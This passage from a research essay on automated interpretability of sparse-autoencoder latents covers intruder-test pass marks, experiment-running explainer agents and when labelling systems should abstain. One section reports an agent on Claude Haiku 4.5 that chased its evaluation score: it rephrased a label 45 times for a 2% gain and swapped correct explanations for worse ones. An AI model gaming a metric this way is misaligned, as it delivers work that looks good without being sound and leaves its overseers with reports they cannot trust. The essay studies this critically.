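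If latents must pass the test before they are labelled, the test needs a pass mark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 50 sets of snippets per latent. A judge who guesses gets at least 16 of 50 right only 3% of the time, so a pass mark of 32% would reject nearly all latents without a pattern. It would also reject 57% of latents with a pattern so faint that the judge's true accuracy is 30%. The human judges saw only 10 to 20 sets per latent. With 10 sets, a similarly strict pass mark is five right answers, or 50%.

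A judge might also spot the intruder by the scatter of its marks, since they fall on random tokens while the activating snippets have their real marks. A researcher could check for this by taking the four "activating" snippets from four different latents, each with its real marks. If a judge still found the intruder more than 20% of the time, the marks would be the likely reason.

A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with an embedding model, which turns each snippet into a vector. It tests whether activating snippets are closer to each other than to inactive ones. Standard embedding models did poorly, so the researchers trained one on latents whose labels had already scored above 0.7 on both detection and fuzzing. The trained model may be less useful for finding patterns that explainers miss, because it learned from the kinds of pattern they can already describe.

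A 2025 version of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* called latents that fail the test, with an accuracy of 20% or less, "clearly uninterpretable". The version published in 2026 is more cautious and calls them "probably uninterpretable just by looking at activating contexts", which allows for latents like the one for reputation.

In a further experiment, all five snippets activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of the activation range than the other four. When four snippets were from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. In the reverse case, it picked out the strong one about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One explanation is that the strongest snippets resemble each other, while the weakest have no clear pattern. An explainer that reads only the strongest snippets would then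 have less reason to abstain than one that reads snippets from the whole range.

### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer that can run experiments has a better basis for abstaining, because the experiments can refute its hypotheses. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *SAGE*, using GPT-5 in every role. The system forms four hypotheses from the ten snippets that activate a latent most strongly. It tests each hypothesis by writing a text that should activate the latent and measuring the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different text. Rejecting all four would be a good reason to abstain.

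However, the prompts require the system to form specific hypotheses and allow at most three rounds of final review, after which it must draw its conclusion "regardless". Han and colleagues don't report how often all the hypotheses failed or what the system did when that happened.

They compared the labels with Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5, for ten latents in each of four layers of three models. One measure was the share of sentences written from the label that activated the latent to at least half its highest known strength. The new labels scored higher in all twelve layers, and in one layer the share rose from 0.12 to 0.67. But in two layers of Qwen3-4B, the new labels reached only 0.23 and 0.28, so over 70% of the sentences failed. A system allowed to abstain could have withheld the labels whose sentences nearly all failed.

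Experiments can also prevent a mistaken abstention. According to the label that Han's system wrote, one unit in Qwen3-4B responds to "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". These words are unrelated in meaning, so an explainer that only read the snippets might reasonably have abstained. The system tested spellings and found that letter sequences mattered. Han and colleagues give no separate score for this label, so it could still be too closely fitted to a few words.

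Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, come closer to letting the system abstain. Their agent revises its first label up to four times, tests each version on new prompts and ranks them all on seven measures. If labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent flags the latent as having several senses and reports all of them. For one latent, the candidates included code and equations, medical research, and terms from pharmacology and geometry. A latent with no pattern might produce a similar mixture, because the ranking only compares the candidates with each other. The main safeguard against this is a minimum coherence rating from a judge model, and a flagged latent still gets several labels rather than none.

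The evidence that the revisions help is also weaker than it looks. If the original label and its four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. A revision ranked first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With GPT-4o mini the figure was 64%, so the original label ranked first more often than chance would predict.

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies larger model components, likewise ends its run by returning a final hypothesis. So even an agent that runs experiments can abstain only if its designers allow it to.

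### An agent that chased the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) found that incentives matter as well as instructions. They began by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They wanted labels that were complete, short, robust to edge cases, clear about their limits and explicit about effects on the output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed on at least one count. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. Most of these labels described a real pattern incompletely, so the 38% is not a rate of invented themes.

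They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to fix these faults. The agent could look at weak activations, write texts designed to disprove its own hypothesis, amplify the latent and score its draft labels. They compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 latents.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best of the three |
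|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 latent |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 latents |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 latents |

The agent and Delphi each won on 13 of the 27 latents, so a gap of about two points on such a small sample doesn't show that either is better. Every method labeled all 27 latents, so the comparison can't measure abstention.

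On one latent, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating further. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It seldom amplified latents to see their effects, because what it learned that way didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi, perhaps partly because some labels scored well by chance.

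An agent with this incentive has no reason to abstain, because a worthless label scores about 0.5 on detection, and sometimes more by chance, while an abstention scores zero. Paulo and colleagues suggest using label scores as feedback to train explainers, which could train the explainer to favor labels over abstentions too. The agent's incentives would match the publishing rule if a supported label added $g$ to its reward, an unsupported label subtracted $c$, and an abstention left it unchanged.

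Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels more accurate by the five criteria, yet these labels scored far lower on detection and fuzzing. One expert wrote that a latent activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Another human label held up in manual tests but scored 30.5%. The experts had added qualifications to cover the weaker activations, which made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier than the strongest ones. The scorer applied these qualifications poorly.

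Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low human scores as weak evidence that the SAE limits how high labels can score. But the experts weren't writing for the scorer, so their scores are little evidence of how high a label could score. They do show that abstaining whenever a score is low is risky, since a rule that withheld every label with a detection score below 60% would have discarded the average human label.

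### Abstaining on dense latents

The harm of abstaining too often is especially clear for dense latents. An explainer that reports only patterns it finds in their snippets should often answer that it sees none, yet Sun's team could measure a function for many of these latents. Zhuo and colleagues note that latents which act on the output often have diffuse contexts, and their explainer can label such a latent "Say" followed by what it promotes. For the latent whose most affected tokens begin with R, including a list of those tokens in the prompt could turn an abstention into a correct label. Such a list would help less with latents that track position or the uncertainty of a prediction.

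Their prompt could also produce needless abstentions. It bans phrases such as "activates on nouns" because they describe the latent rather than the concept. For some dense latents, though, a label like this is the best one available. An explainer that applies the ban too literally will output either a narrower, wrong theme or "Uninterpretable".

A latent whose activity is spread over many words can still have a useful label. Parkhamchuk and Payne call a latent diffuse if every token accounts for less than 10% of its activation. Delphi's labels for the five diffuse latents in their sample averaged 76.2% across the three scores, compared with 89.5% for the five most concentrated ones. Diffuse latents aren't necessarily dense, and five is a tiny sample, but abstaining on all of them would have discarded labels with some predictive value.

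Counting latents also doesn't show how much a reader loses. In the earlier example of 30 very dense latents, abstaining on all of them would barely change $b$, but it would leave 30% of the activity without a label. Inventing labels for all 30 would mislead the reader just as often. Density raises both $g$ and $c$, and if it raises them by the same factor, the threshold $c/(g+c)$ doesn't change. But a better label is worth more effort for a dense latent. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, so investigating 30 dense latents would cost at most about $50, compared with at least $6,400 for all 16,384 latents of a small dictionary.

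The reason for an abstention determines what a researcher should try next, but "Uninterpretable" covers noisy, contradictory and insufficient evidence alike. If the contexts are diffuse, the researcher can look next at the latent's effects and where in the text it activates. If there are too few contexts, a language model can write more. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) trains a model to write text that activates a given direction. With eight attempts per latent, the model activated 89% of the SAE latents tested. But explainers wrote worse labels from these texts than from ordinary corpus text, so the method is most useful for latents that the corpus rarely activates.
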